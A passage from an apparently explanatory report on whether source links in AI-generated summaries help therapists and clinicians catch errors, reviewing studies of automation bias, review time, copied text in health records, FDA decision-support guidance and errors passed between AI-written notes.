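Providing sources reduced participants' acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points when the answer had no explanation and by six when it had one. An AI summary of a client's month is fluent and detailed, more like an answer with an explanation, so six points is probably the better estimate for such summaries. Participants were also slightly more likely to accept right answers when they had sources, which suggests that the sources improved their judgement and didn't just make them warier.

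In earlier interviews by the same team, people answered questions with help from the real ChatGPT. They answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and in seven of those cases they had checked a source. One participant accepted a calculation about grains of rice on a Go board until they saw in a source that ChatGPT had the board's size wrong.

But when Theta was wrong, participants who opened a link still usually answered incorrectly. They were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for participants who had links but didn't open them. Opening a link may account for only part of this 13-point gap, because people who choose to click may be more careful anyway.

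Checking was difficult partly because each link led to a whole web page, much longer than a journal entry, where participants had to find the relevant figure. But participants also missed evidence in the explanations themselves. Three of Theta's wrong explanations were self-contradictory. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Among participants who saw a self-contradictory explanation, 69.7% still accepted the wrong answer, compared with 83.3% of those who saw a consistent one.

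More detailed links may make people more sceptical without changing what they do. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) studied 26 scientists and engineers at NASA, each of whom edited two AI-written texts about four papers on Mars exploration. They could question an AI assistant about the papers, and both versions of the assistant had source links. In the ordinary version, clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the matching passage. The new version, PaperTrail, split each answer into separate claims, matched them with claims and evidence in the papers, and marked any without support. It also listed relevant claims from the papers that the answer had left out.

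Participants rated their trust in the model at 3.68 out of 7 after using PaperTrail, compared with 4.22 after using the version with ordinary links. But they didn't edit the texts more with PaperTrail. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged text, the edited texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with the ordinary version. Participants clicked on source features about 12 times per task with PaperTrail and eight times with the ordinary version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

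Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this gap between trust and behaviour partly to time. They had suggested 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and more than half the participants complained of time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also found PaperTrail cluttered and rated it harder to use.

The amount of editing is a crude measure of how many errors people catch, though. Changing a crew size from 63 to 36 would correct a serious mistake and barely alter the score. The links were also attached to the assistant's answers, not to the text participants were editing, so anyone who doubted a sentence in the text had to ask about it first. The researchers planted no errors, so PaperTrail's users may have corrected more mistakes without rewriting more. The study does show that scores on a trust questionnaire, the kind of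 measure used in the TheraTrack pilot, can change a good deal while people's behaviour stays much the same.

### Physicians with the evidence in front of them

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. The review's clearest medical example is a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

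| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This experiment needed no source links because every radiologist looked at the source itself, the mammogram. Even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Reading a mammogram is much harder than reading a journal entry, so therapists would probably notice a larger share of mismatches. But the result shows that a suggestion can change how experts interpret evidence they have already opened.

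Biro and colleagues found something similar in 2025 with AI-drafted replies to patients. In their simulation, described in Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two failed to recognise an emergency. One patient had signs of a possible blood clot, and a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, which the draft treated as a stomach bug.

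In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians reviewed AI-generated drafts containing four errors. At least 13 of them missed any given error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts without any edits. On average, a physician missed two thirds of the errors, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

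These figures also show why edits are poor evidence of checking. For each faulty draft, at least 65% of the physicians missed the error but at most 45% sent the draft unedited, so at least 20% edited the draft and left the error in.

Neither account of the experiment mentions source links. A link to the patient's medication list might have exposed the misspelled drug. It would have helped little with the two emergencies, because the physicians had been given the patients' messages, which contained the warning signs, along with the drafts. Only five of the 20 physicians flagged the reply about the child. Spotting that error required medical judgement as well as comparison, so it was harder than noticing that a client did go to dinner. But therapists face a similar task when they have to recognise that a summary has described a worrying entry as ordinary.

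*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

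Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the cases had flawed recommendations, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The trial's abstract mentions no source links. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician, so some in the flawed group may never have seen an error. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may well have helped, but it clearly didn't stop the errors from lowering physicians' scores.

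### The hospital summaries that got links afterwards

The study that led NYU Langone to add source links to its AI summaries is closer to what a therapist does when reading a summary. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians' own summaries of 100 hospital stays with AI versions. Ten doctors in training spent ten minutes on each patient's record and then had three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing who or what had written it. The AI summaries did not yet have source links.

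The doctors changed 31.5% of the text in the AI summaries and 44.8% in the physicians' summaries. Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, also without knowing which ones the AI had drafted. They rated the AI versions more complete but found more made-up or mistaken content in them. The physician version had fewer such errors in 52 of 200 comparisons, and the AI version had fewer in 19. The other 129 showed no difference, and most of the differences were slight.

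The AI summaries were better in some respects and probably needed fewer changes, so the lighter editing doesn't show that the doctors were careless. Small and colleagues didn't count the errors before editing, so the AI summaries may have started with more errors, or the doctors may have missed a larger share. The full record was too long for the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the software had to summarise summaries, which often put events in the wrong order. Newer models don't need this workaround.

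*Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the study, points out that the doctors didn't know the patients and had little time, so they may have been unable to detect subtle errors. It calls the new links a key feature for clinicians who need to verify statements quickly. That is plausible, but the links were added after the study, so the study provides no evidence that they work. Becker's Hospital Review reports that NYU Langone has planned a randomised trial in which only some clinicians would have the tool. Such a trial could show whether notes improve overall, but it couldn't separate the effect of the links from that of the summaries.

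### The case for links: Scout

The trial of Scout, Duke's search and summary tool, offers more favorable evidence for links. Scout provides citations and, when a claim is based on a note, also shows the relevant passage on an "evidence card." There is good reason to hope that links help, because clinicians defer more to AI when its output is harder to check, according to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

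Gao and colleagues had 20 physicians, nurses and other staff each complete ten tasks using the charts of patients they didn't know. The tasks came from seven specialties, including psychiatry. Each participant used Scout for five patients and the health record alone for the other five. The researchers asked them to verify their work when using Scout, either through its citations or in the record.

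A typical task took 9.67 minutes with the record alone and 6.03 minutes with Scout, or 37.6% less. Senior physicians who knew the patients' charts scored the results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method the participant had used:

| Quality | Difference with Scout | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.20 | −0.20 to +0.61 |
| Completeness | +0.84 | +0.44 to +1.24 |
| Relevance | +0.05 | −0.33 to +0.43 |

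Before the trial, the researchers set half a point as the largest loss of quality they would accept. The intervals rule out a loss that large on all three measures. So people who were told to verify could work faster with a linked AI tool and be about as accurate as people who searched the chart themselves. This is the best evidence so far that checking an AI's work can be practical in a clinical setting.

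It is unclear how much the links helped, because the trial compared Scout with the health record alone, not with a version of Scout without links. Gao and colleagues give no figure in the article for how often participants opened the citations, and they planted no errors, so participants could have scored well because they caught Scout's mistakes or because Scout made few.

An audit of Scout's output suggests that it made few. Another language model, GPT-4.1, broke the output for all 70 tasks into separate claims and compared each with the patient's chart. It flagged 51 claims as unsupported and found no problems in 47 of the outputs. The researchers then checked every claim for five patients by hand:

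| Result of the manual check | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported, and GPT-4.1 had agreed | 170 |
| Supported, but GPT-4.1 had flagged them | 11 |
| True, but without a proper citation | 2 |
| Unsupported for other reasons | 4 |
| Total | 187 |

Only four of the 187 claims, or about 2%, seem to have been wrong in substance. These five patients accounted for 17 of the 51 flags, so their summaries were probably worse than average. With so few errors, the participants could have been nearly as accurate without opening any links.

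One of the two main types of error would also have been hard to catch by opening the link. Scout sometimes relied on outdated information that a newer note contradicted. A reader who opened the citation would have found an older note that agreed with the claim, just as Nora's therapist would find a March entry confirming that her sleep had improved.

Participants rated their satisfaction with their own performance about five points lower on a 100-point scale when they used Scout, even though the senior physicians found no loss of quality. Gao and colleagues suggest that people become more familiar with information when they find it themselves than when they review what an AI has found. Therapists may feel this more strongly, since reading a client's journal is also a way of getting to know the client.

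In a larger trial that began in February 2026, UCLA randomly assigned 284 outpatient clinicians to use Epic's chart summaries or to work as usual for 90 days. A copy of the March registry entry on Syfrah (2026) gives an expected completion date of 1 May 2026, but that is only 67 days after the start, so the trial probably ran longer. No results seem to have appeared by early December.

UCLA's trial, *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, may reveal little about whether readers catch errors. Its main outcome is how demanding clinicians find preparing for a visit, and the other outcomes named in the trial's entry include time spent in the chart, job satisfaction and ease of use. The official title also describes the aim as reducing "cognitive task load". The entry doesn't mention source links, and the trial excludes psychologists. The software doesn't store the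 summaries in the patient's chart, which would make it hard to compare what clinicians read with the notes later.

### A rough estimate

The formula for catching an error can now take in some of this evidence. The first term is now the chance that the error is visible at the link at all, which excludes omissions as well as errors where the link leads to the wrong entry or to one that seems to confirm the mistake:

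P(caught) = P(error visible at the link) × P(link opened) × P(error recognised)

Each probability assumes that the previous step has succeeded. These are plausible starting values:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Error visible at the link | 0.6 | Assumed |
| Link opened | 0.10 | Ding and colleagues' figure for the public, rounded |
| Error recognised | 0.8 | Assumed |

Readers would catch about 5% of errors through the links (0.6 × 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.048). If they opened every link, they would catch 48%.

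The assumed 0.6 for the share of errors that links can expose may be too high. If each report in the MedAgentBrief pilot represents one error, more than half of the errors were omissions, and links could have exposed at most 47%. The assumed 0.8 for the share of those errors that readers catch after opening a link could also be too high. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened links for 25% of wrong answers and then answered correctly 37% of the time. With those figures, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.37, or about 6%. This is close to the first estimate because people opened links more often than in that estimate but were less likely to catch the error once they had. If people opened every link, the formula would give 22% instead of 48%.

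Neither experiment with the public closely resembles therapy. Participants either didn't know the subject or asked about whatever came to mind, and nothing depended on the answer. Their payment was fixed, so they earned nothing for the extra time spent checking. A therapist has a professional duty to get the facts right and may have to defend her notes later. Her links lead to a few paragraphs by someone she knows rather than to an unfamiliar website. These differences should make her more likely to open a link and to recognise an error when she does.

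Other differences suggest that a therapist would check less than the participants did. She uses the same tool week after week, and her employer may have chosen it for her, which can seem like a guarantee. She may have written a treatment plan that the summary appears to confirm. She reads the summary to save time, whereas the participants had nothing else to do. The experiments with physicians show that people can miss errors despite a professional duty, but they don't show how often physicians would have opened a link.

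The formula also leaves out errors that therapists catch without the links, such as when a statement conflicts with what the client said last week. CAIA's counsellors seem to have caught many of the errors they found this way. So 5% is an estimate of only what the links contribute, and a therapist's overall catch rate could be considerably higher.

### Why rare errors are easier to miss

When a tool makes few errors, people can become worse at finding the ones that remain. Biro and colleagues suggest this as one reason the physicians did so badly. In a passage quoted in Medical Economics, they write that most drafts had no errors and that this "may have resulted in vigilance decrement", a decline in attention during long periods of monitoring. Their experiment couldn't confirm this because every physician saw the same number of errors.

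One likely cause is that checking a reliable tool rarely turns up an error. In the hand-checked sample from Scout, a reader would have had to open about 47 links to find one claim that was wrong in substance. If she recognised four out of five such errors, she would have to open nearly 60 links for each one she caught. After a few weeks of this, most people would check less, and they could reasonably defend doing so.

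Rare errors also affect what readers make of the evidence once they have opened it. Suppose a therapist skims Tuesday's entry about the dinner and has a vague sense that it doesn't quite match the summary. Suppose also that this feeling is four times as common with false statements as with true ones. How seriously she should take it depends on how many errors she expects:

odds that the statement is false = odds before reading × 4

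If she expects one statement in five to be false, the odds of an error are 1 to 4 before she reads. The feeling raises them to 4 to 4, an even chance, and she will probably read the entry again. If she expects one in 50, the feeling raises the odds from 1 to 49 to 4 to 49, or about 8%, and she will probably attribute it to haste. The entry and the summary are the same in both cases. She could be alert and still miss more errors as the tool improves, because the same feeling is less likely to indicate a mistake.

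Readers may therefore catch a smaller share of errors in everyday use than in experiments. Biro and colleagues put errors into 22% of the drafts, Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms, and half of Theta's answers were wrong. A draft contains several statements, so the 22% of drafts isn't directly comparable with Scout's 2% of claims. Still, readers in these experiments met errors far more often than users of a good tool would, and they missed most of them.

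Some evidence suggests that checking does not decline quickly. Ding and colleagues expected participants to check fewer citations over the course of ten questions, but found no such trend. However, participants typically finished the study in 17 minutes, which is too short to show what happens after months of use. They also never learned which answers were right, so they had no experience of the tool being reliable that might have led them to check less. Subramanian and Rosner call for long-term studies of how using AI changes clinicians' behaviour.

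Fewer errors are still better for clients overall, even if the therapist catches a smaller share of them. If ten out of 100 statements are false and she catches four, six remain. If a better model makes only two false statements and she catches neither, two remain. But she would then be relying almost entirely on the model, and the links would give her very little protection if it misreported something serious.

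## How much time is there to check?

Opening one source link takes seconds, but a summary may contain 20 links, and a therapist may see eight clients in a day. Checking all 20 linked statements would take about five minutes, roughly as long as physicians at US clinics spend reading each patient's record. If the client had written for only a week, the therapist could probably read the whole journal in less time.

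### Minutes in a physician's day

J. Marc Overhage and David McCallie used software logs from 2018 to measure how long about 155,000 US physicians spent in the health record. The physicians averaged 16 minutes and 14 seconds per patient over roughly 100 million appointments, a third of it reading the chart, according to the abstract in PNHP's *16 minutes EHR time per ambulatory patient*. Rapaport's news report on the study puts chart review at about 5 minutes and 22 seconds. Don McCanne, a family doctor commenting on the abstract, points out that a physician who sees four patients an hour can't fit 16 minutes of record time per patient into the day.

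Holmgren, Sinsky and colleagues (2024), in *National Comparison of Ambulatory Physician Electronic Health Record Use Across Specialties*, analysed logs from 200,081 US physicians between November 2021 and April 2022. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, physicians spent 5.8 hours in the record, including 1.1 hours on chart review. About 42% of this time fell outside clinic hours or on days without appointments. The logging software stopped counting after five seconds without a keystroke or mouse movement, so it missed some of the time physicians spent reading long paragraphs without scrolling, and the figure for chart review may be too low.

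Estimates of total record time per visit vary widely. *System-Level Factors and Time Spent on Electronic Health Records* reports a median of 36.2 minutes for primary care physicians. *Differences in Clinician Electronic Health Record Use* reports that general internists average 121.5 minutes of record time and 11.5 patients a day, or under 11 minutes per patient. The studies probably define active time differently, so five minutes of reading per patient is only a rough guide.

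In a survey about heart failure care, 58% of cardiologists and 64% of general physicians said they spent three to ten minutes in the record before a visit (*Physicians' Use of Electronic Health Record Data Elements and Decision Support Tools*). Clinicians also use the record while the patient is in the room. Observers at the US Veterans Health Administration found that in-person primary care visits lasted 23.9 minutes on average and that clinicians spent 35% of that time, about eight minutes, on the record (*Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*).

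Reviewing a difficult chart takes far longer than five minutes. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians each reviewed three complex cases. They took 24 minutes and 20 seconds on average, ranging from about nine to 57 minutes. A physician with only five minutes has to skip most of such a chart, so a summary is attractive, but there is little time to check it.

### The therapist's ten minutes

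The therapists Wang and colleagues surveyed named review time as one of three main obstacles to tracking homework. One said she had to upload a document to her practice software and then "filter through documents and open multiple tabs." These comments don't show how long review takes, so the therapist's figures below are assumptions.

Suppose she sees eight clients a day for 50 minutes each, starting on the hour. Each summary contains 20 linked statements, and each check takes 15 seconds:

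checking time = 20 statements × 15 seconds × 8 clients = 40 minutes a day

She also has to read the summaries. Suppose that each is 300 words long, that clients write 150 words a day, and that she reads 240 words a minute:

| Preparation | Minutes per client | Minutes for eight clients |
|---|---|---|
| Read the summary only | 1.3 | 10 |
| Read the summary and check five statements | 2.5 | 20 |
| Read the summary and check all 20 statements | 6.3 | 50 |
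| Read one week of entries | 4.4 | 35 |
| Read three weeks of entries | 13.1 | 105 |

Checking every statement in a summary takes longer than reading a week's journal but less than half as long as reading three weeks of it. The two methods take the same time at 1,500 words, or ten entries. For shorter journals, a therapist who intends to check every statement would do better to read the entries, where she would also see anything the summary left out. Many clients write less than 150 words a day, which strengthens the case for reading.

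Fifteen seconds per check is also optimistic. A therapist reading 240 words a minute can read 60 words in that time, enough for a highlighted passage and a sentence or two around it. Reading a whole 150-word entry takes about 38 seconds, and the example of the sister who wouldn't pick up the phone shows why a therapist may have to read to the end. To check a statement that condenses twenty such entries, a therapist would need 12.5 minutes to read them all, which is longer than the gap between clients.

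Even the 6.3 minutes would leave her less than four minutes to write up the last session, return a call or get a glass of water. She could check in the evening instead, when physicians do much of their own record work. The 40 minutes a day would add up to three hours and 20 minutes in a five-day week. Unlike a trial monitor, a therapist who earns a fee per session would not be paid for this work.

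Checking five statements per client is easier to fit in. If two of the 20 statements are false and the therapist picks five at random, she has a 45% chance of checking at least one of the false ones.

### Twenty-four reports and no time saved

A small pilot shows how checking can use up the time that a draft was supposed to save. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that drafts reports on how well patients with long-term conditions, such as diabetes and high blood pressure, are following their treatment. Each section of the draft appears beside a chart of the relevant data, on one page where the physician can edit and approve the text. The layout is meant to make checking quick.

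Three physicians reviewed eight reports each. They rated every draft from 1 to 10 on 12 aspects, where 5 represented their usual practice of writing by hand. Writing a report that way typically takes at least 15 minutes. The drafts scored 4.86 overall. The physicians changed an estimated 8.3% of the content, raised one minor concern and found no critical safety problem. Yet the average rating for time and effort saved was 4.79, which did not differ significantly from 5.

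The researchers conclude that review took about as long as writing because physicians felt they had to verify everything. They call this an "accountability paradox". The physician remains responsible for the draft no matter how accurate it is, and malpractice insurance often excludes incidents involving AI.

The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The result for time comes from the three physicians' ratings rather than measured times, and their averages differed (4.00, 5.00 and 5.38). The main statistical test treats the 24 ratings as independent, although each physician supplied eight of them. The researchers also chose mostly high-risk cases, with 14 of the 24 marked urgent, so the physicians had more reason than usual to be thorough.

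Being professionally responsible for a draft doesn't always lead clinicians to check it fully, either. In the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, at least 35% of physicians sent any given faulty draft unedited, presumably saving time. The two studies together suggest that clinicians save little time unless they trust the draft instead of reading every line.

Scout is the best counterexample, since its users saved more than a third of their time even though they were told to verify. Checking a citation spared them a slow search through a long, unfamiliar chart. A therapist with a month of unread journals is in a similar position, but one with seven short entries has little searching to avoid.

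Evidence that AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded appointments, save time is mixed. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies of scribes and related documentation software. Most implementation studies found that clinicians spent less time on notes, but few had a control group. In a trial that compared two scribes with usual care, the changes were modest and only one scribe did better than usual care. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. By comparison, physicians in the 2018 logs spent 3 minutes and 51 seconds per patient on all their documentation, although those notes may have been shorter.

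Review can be well worth clinicians' time. In one study that O'Kane and colleagues cite, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made with speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But reviewers of such notes can often remember the conversation or dictation, unlike a therapist who hasn't read the journals.

The time saved by scribes also varied considerably between clinicians. Some of that variation may reflect how closely they read the drafts, because someone who approves a note after a glance will save more time than someone who checks each line. A large average saving could therefore mean that the drafts need little correction or that users have stopped looking for mistakes. TheraTrack's good workload ratings are similarly ambiguous, because the time it saves depends on how many statements therapists would check before a real session.

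### Who else might notice

A hospital physician may have to act on a summary within minutes. Suppose it wrongly states that a patient has no drug allergies, and the physician orders penicillin. A pharmacist may compare the order with the allergy list, a nurse may ask the patient before giving the drug, and a colleague may know about an earlier reaction. If each of the three had an independent 30% chance of noticing, together they would catch the error about two thirds of the time:

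1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.66

In practice their chances are not independent. If all three read the same summary, they may all believe it. A colleague may also copy the false statement into a later note, where it looks like confirmation from a second source. So a larger team helps most when its members work from different information, such as the pharmacy's own records or the patient's answer.

Therapists mostly work alone. In a private practice, the therapist may be the only person who ever opens a client's journal. A supervisor or colleague usually hears about a case from the therapist, so if the therapist believes that a client cancelled dinner with her brother, they will believe it too.

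The therapist has advantages that a physician on a busy ward lacks. Few decisions in weekly therapy depend on whether a client went to a dinner on Tuesday, so a mistake can often go uncorrected for several days without doing harm. She can also ask the client, "How did dinner with your brother go?", which takes a few seconds and could expose the error without anyone opening a link. An open question works better than "I see you cancelled dinner", which invites the client to explain a cancellation that never happened or to let the mistake pass.

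However, the client can correct only what comes up. Nora's summary left out her entry of 7 April, in which she wrote that she didn't want to be alive. If her therapist reads the summary before a session on 13 April, six days have passed since that entry. If neither of them raises the subject, the next opportunity is on 20 April, and by then a new summary may cover only the latest week. On a hospital ward, staff would see Nora every day and might notice something was wrong even if they had never read the entry.

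A paper journal would be no faster, since the therapist wouldn't see it until Nora brought it to a session, but the therapist would then have a good chance of finding the sentence. Therapy therefore allows more time to correct ordinary mistakes than a hospital does, but has fewer safeguards against the one that could lead to a client's death.

### Urgency in the US rules

US regulators also treat time as a condition for independent checking. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Its current guidance on programs that support clinical decisions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains when such a program is not a device. It must meet four legal criteria:

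1. It doesn't acquire or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of those recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

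According to the FDA, software for a critical, time-sensitive task can't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The agency also says that automation bias increases when people must act urgently. On this view, a sepsis alarm is a device even if it displays every lab result behind the warning.

The FDA used to consider urgency under the third criterion, but officials said in a March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that it now counts only under the fourth. The agency still doesn't define "time-critical", as the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours fails the fourth criterion, but officials said that not every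 program that predicts harm within 24 hours does.

This guidance can cover summaries for therapists, and an ordinary one could probably qualify as a non-device. The FDA counts psychologists, clinical social workers and other licensed practitioners as health professionals. It lists patient data reports and summaries among the functions that can meet the third criterion. Officials said at the town hall that software based on a language model can also qualify if it sufficiently enables independent review. But the guidance has no example of a journal summary, so a developer would have to argue by analogy.

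Source links would help with that argument but might not be enough. The FDA also recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how they tested it, and that the output flag missing data. One FDA example is a program that ranks depression treatments. Although the decision isn't urgent and the professional can see which patient data the program used, the FDA treats the program as a device because she can't see the full studies behind the ranking or which of them best match her patient.

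Some features could take a therapist's tool outside the exemption. Software that analyses a client's voice to make recommendations about mental health would probably fail the first two criteria, according to the FDA. Wearable data are less clear, since the agency accepts average daily step counts in one example but treats readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. A version that gave recommendations directly to clients would fail the third criterion, because clients are not health professionals.

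Risk alerts are the hardest case. TheraTrack has a heading for them in its summaries, which a therapist might read days after the client wrote the entry. An immediate warning that a client may be suicidal would be much more like the sepsis alarm. Officials said that an alert can still be a non-device if the professional has enough time to consider its basis, so the warning's status may depend on how quickly the developer intends the therapist to act. A quicker warning would do more to protect Nora but would be more likely to make the software a device.

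These rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which includes language models. MedTech Dive notes that the paper is not new policy and that the agency took comments until 19 October. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year. For now, the January 2026 guidance applies, though it isn't legally binding.

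For therapists, the main weakness of the FDA's guidance is that it accounts for how urgent the decision is, but not how busy the reader is. In its examples of acceptable software, the FDA assumes a professional who "is expected to have sufficient time and training" to understand the basis of a recommendation. A therapist deciding what to discuss on Friday is not making a time-critical decision in the FDA's sense, even if she has only four minutes to prepare. The agency may ask a developer for usability tests if it doubts that users can review the basis independently, but it makes no specific recommendations about what those tests should measure. A developer could therefore argue that its summaries meet the fourth criterion without showing that therapists have time to open the links.

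## How far can the source entries themselves be trusted?

A therapist with a free afternoon could open every link and read every entry to the end. She would still learn only whether the summary matches what somebody wrote, and a statement can match its source exactly and still be false. Roughly:

P(statement is true) ≈ P(it matches the entry) × P(the entry is true)

In an invented example, 95% of a summary's statements match their source entries and 90% of the entries are true, so about 86% of the statements are true. Even if perfect checking made every statement match its entry, only 90% of the statements would be true. The accuracy of the entries depends on who wrote them and how, and hospital notes and client journals contain different kinds of errors.

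### Copied text in hospital records

The professional who signs a hospital note may have typed very little of it, even though the software records who signed and when. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017) examined 23,630 notes by medical students, resident doctors and hospital physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, where the software tracks the origin of every character. The writers had typed 18% of the text, copied 46% and imported 36%, according to Miller's *Copy, paste, repeat*. The team's conference abstract, *How Original*, explains that copied text comes from the writer's previous note or from another source, such as an imaging report. Imported text comes from templates or from data that the software inserts, such as lab results.

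The time on such a note shows when the doctor wrote it, but a sentence copied into it may be months older. Michael Wang, one of the researchers, compared copied text to an email forwarded so many times that it is hard to find out who wrote it and when.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) examined all 104 million notes that staff at the University of Pennsylvania's hospitals and clinics wrote from 2015 to 2020. It counted any run of ten words as a duplicate if it had already appeared in that patient's notes. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicate, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. The method misses paraphrases, so there is probably more repetition than these figures show.

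Almost half of the duplicate text (45.9%) matched a note by a different author, though shared templates may account for some of that. If a summary cites four notes for "no drug allergies", a reader may take them for four separate confirmations, even if only the first doctor asked the patient and the other three pasted the sentence from that note. Steinkamp and colleagues warn of "viral copies of errata" that spread through a record until there are too many to correct.

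They also defend clinicians who copy text, because record systems require a new document for every visit or day in hospital, and copying is the main way to keep lasting facts visible. Much of what clinicians copy is presumably still true.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, checked copied passages in 173 notes by resident doctors in an intensive care unit against medication records, orders and radiology reports. They found 521 errors, about three per note, and 86% of the notes contained at least one. In one note, a doctor had pasted "No new imaging" from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past 24 hours. If an AI summary repeated that phrase, checking it against the note would not reveal the error.

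The researchers didn't check the typed text, so these figures don't show that copying is less accurate than typing. A single reviewer judged all the notes. Copied text also goes out of date quickly in intensive care, where patients change faster than most. Omissions made up 61% of the errors and outdated statements 11%. Only outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, and that link was weak.

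The Joint Commission's *Preventing copy and paste errors in EHRs* describes a case in which copying may have contributed to a patient's death. An emergency department found that the patient had an irregular heartbeat and told him to see his own doctor for a stress test. Over the next two years, that doctor pasted the same assessment and plan into the notes of 12 visits and never diagnosed the patient's heart disease. The patient died of a heart attack. Such cases seem uncommon. The advisory cites a study in which copying led to 2.6% of the diagnostic errors that sent patients back for unplanned care.

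The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, advises making copied text easy to recognise, for example by highlighting it. It also advises letting readers see the source, author, date and time of the original, perhaps by hovering over the passage. An ordinary source link would have led to the latest of those 12 notes, with a recent date and a valid signature, whereas showing where the text originated would have revealed that the plan was two years old.

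### When another AI wrote the source

AI tools now draft many clinical notes, so an AI summary may cite a note that another AI wrote. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether errors in such notes carry over into summaries, using the records of 300 hospital patients from a database that predates AI documentation. For each patient, one language model reworded a passage of the record, then wrote a second version that also mentioned, as an unconfirmed possibility, a diagnosis found nowhere in the record. Another model, Gemma-4-26B, summarised the patient's stay from each version of the record. The researchers counted the diagnosis as passed on if it appeared only in the summary of the version that mentioned it.

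Gemma's summaries included 24.6% of the diagnoses that often accompany the patient's main illness and 16.1% of those that rarely do, a difference that could be due to chance. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for the first group and from 2.5% to 23.9% for the second. When the summaries included a diagnosis, they almost always kept it as a possibility rather than stating it as fact.

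A diagnosis mentioned only as a possibility can still do harm. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the added diagnoses to be truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 had reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of those seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. The usual measures of a summary's overall quality didn't detect the problem. A source link wouldn't have exposed it either, because it would have led to a note that mentions the diagnosis.

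In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted AI-written summaries of earlier notes into the records. When these made up half of the text, an AI judge rated the accuracy of the final summary 0.47 points lower, on a five-point scale, than when the same amount of copied human text had been added. This modest effect was about half as large as the variation between repeated runs of the same model. Having a model reword copied human notes without changing their content did no measurable harm, so the damage came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their machine-written style.

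The researchers planted these errors themselves and used fairly small models, so the experiments show that such errors can be copied but not how often this happens in hospitals. They also tested only one round of copying, whereas a real record could go through many.

A therapist's own notes can start the same loop. In the dinner example, the client happened to phone on Monday, and the therapist corrected her progress note. Without that call, the summary tool might have read the note a month later and written, "Client tends to cancel family events." The link would lead to the therapist's signed note and no longer to Tuesday's journal entry, which would still contradict the statement.

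Errors can also enter before anyone writes anything down. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, had three Spanish-speaking medical students act out five medical appointments as patient, clinician and interpreter. The scripts contained 20 deliberate interpreting errors, half of them in what the patient said and half in what the clinician said. Two AI scribes wrote notes from the recordings:

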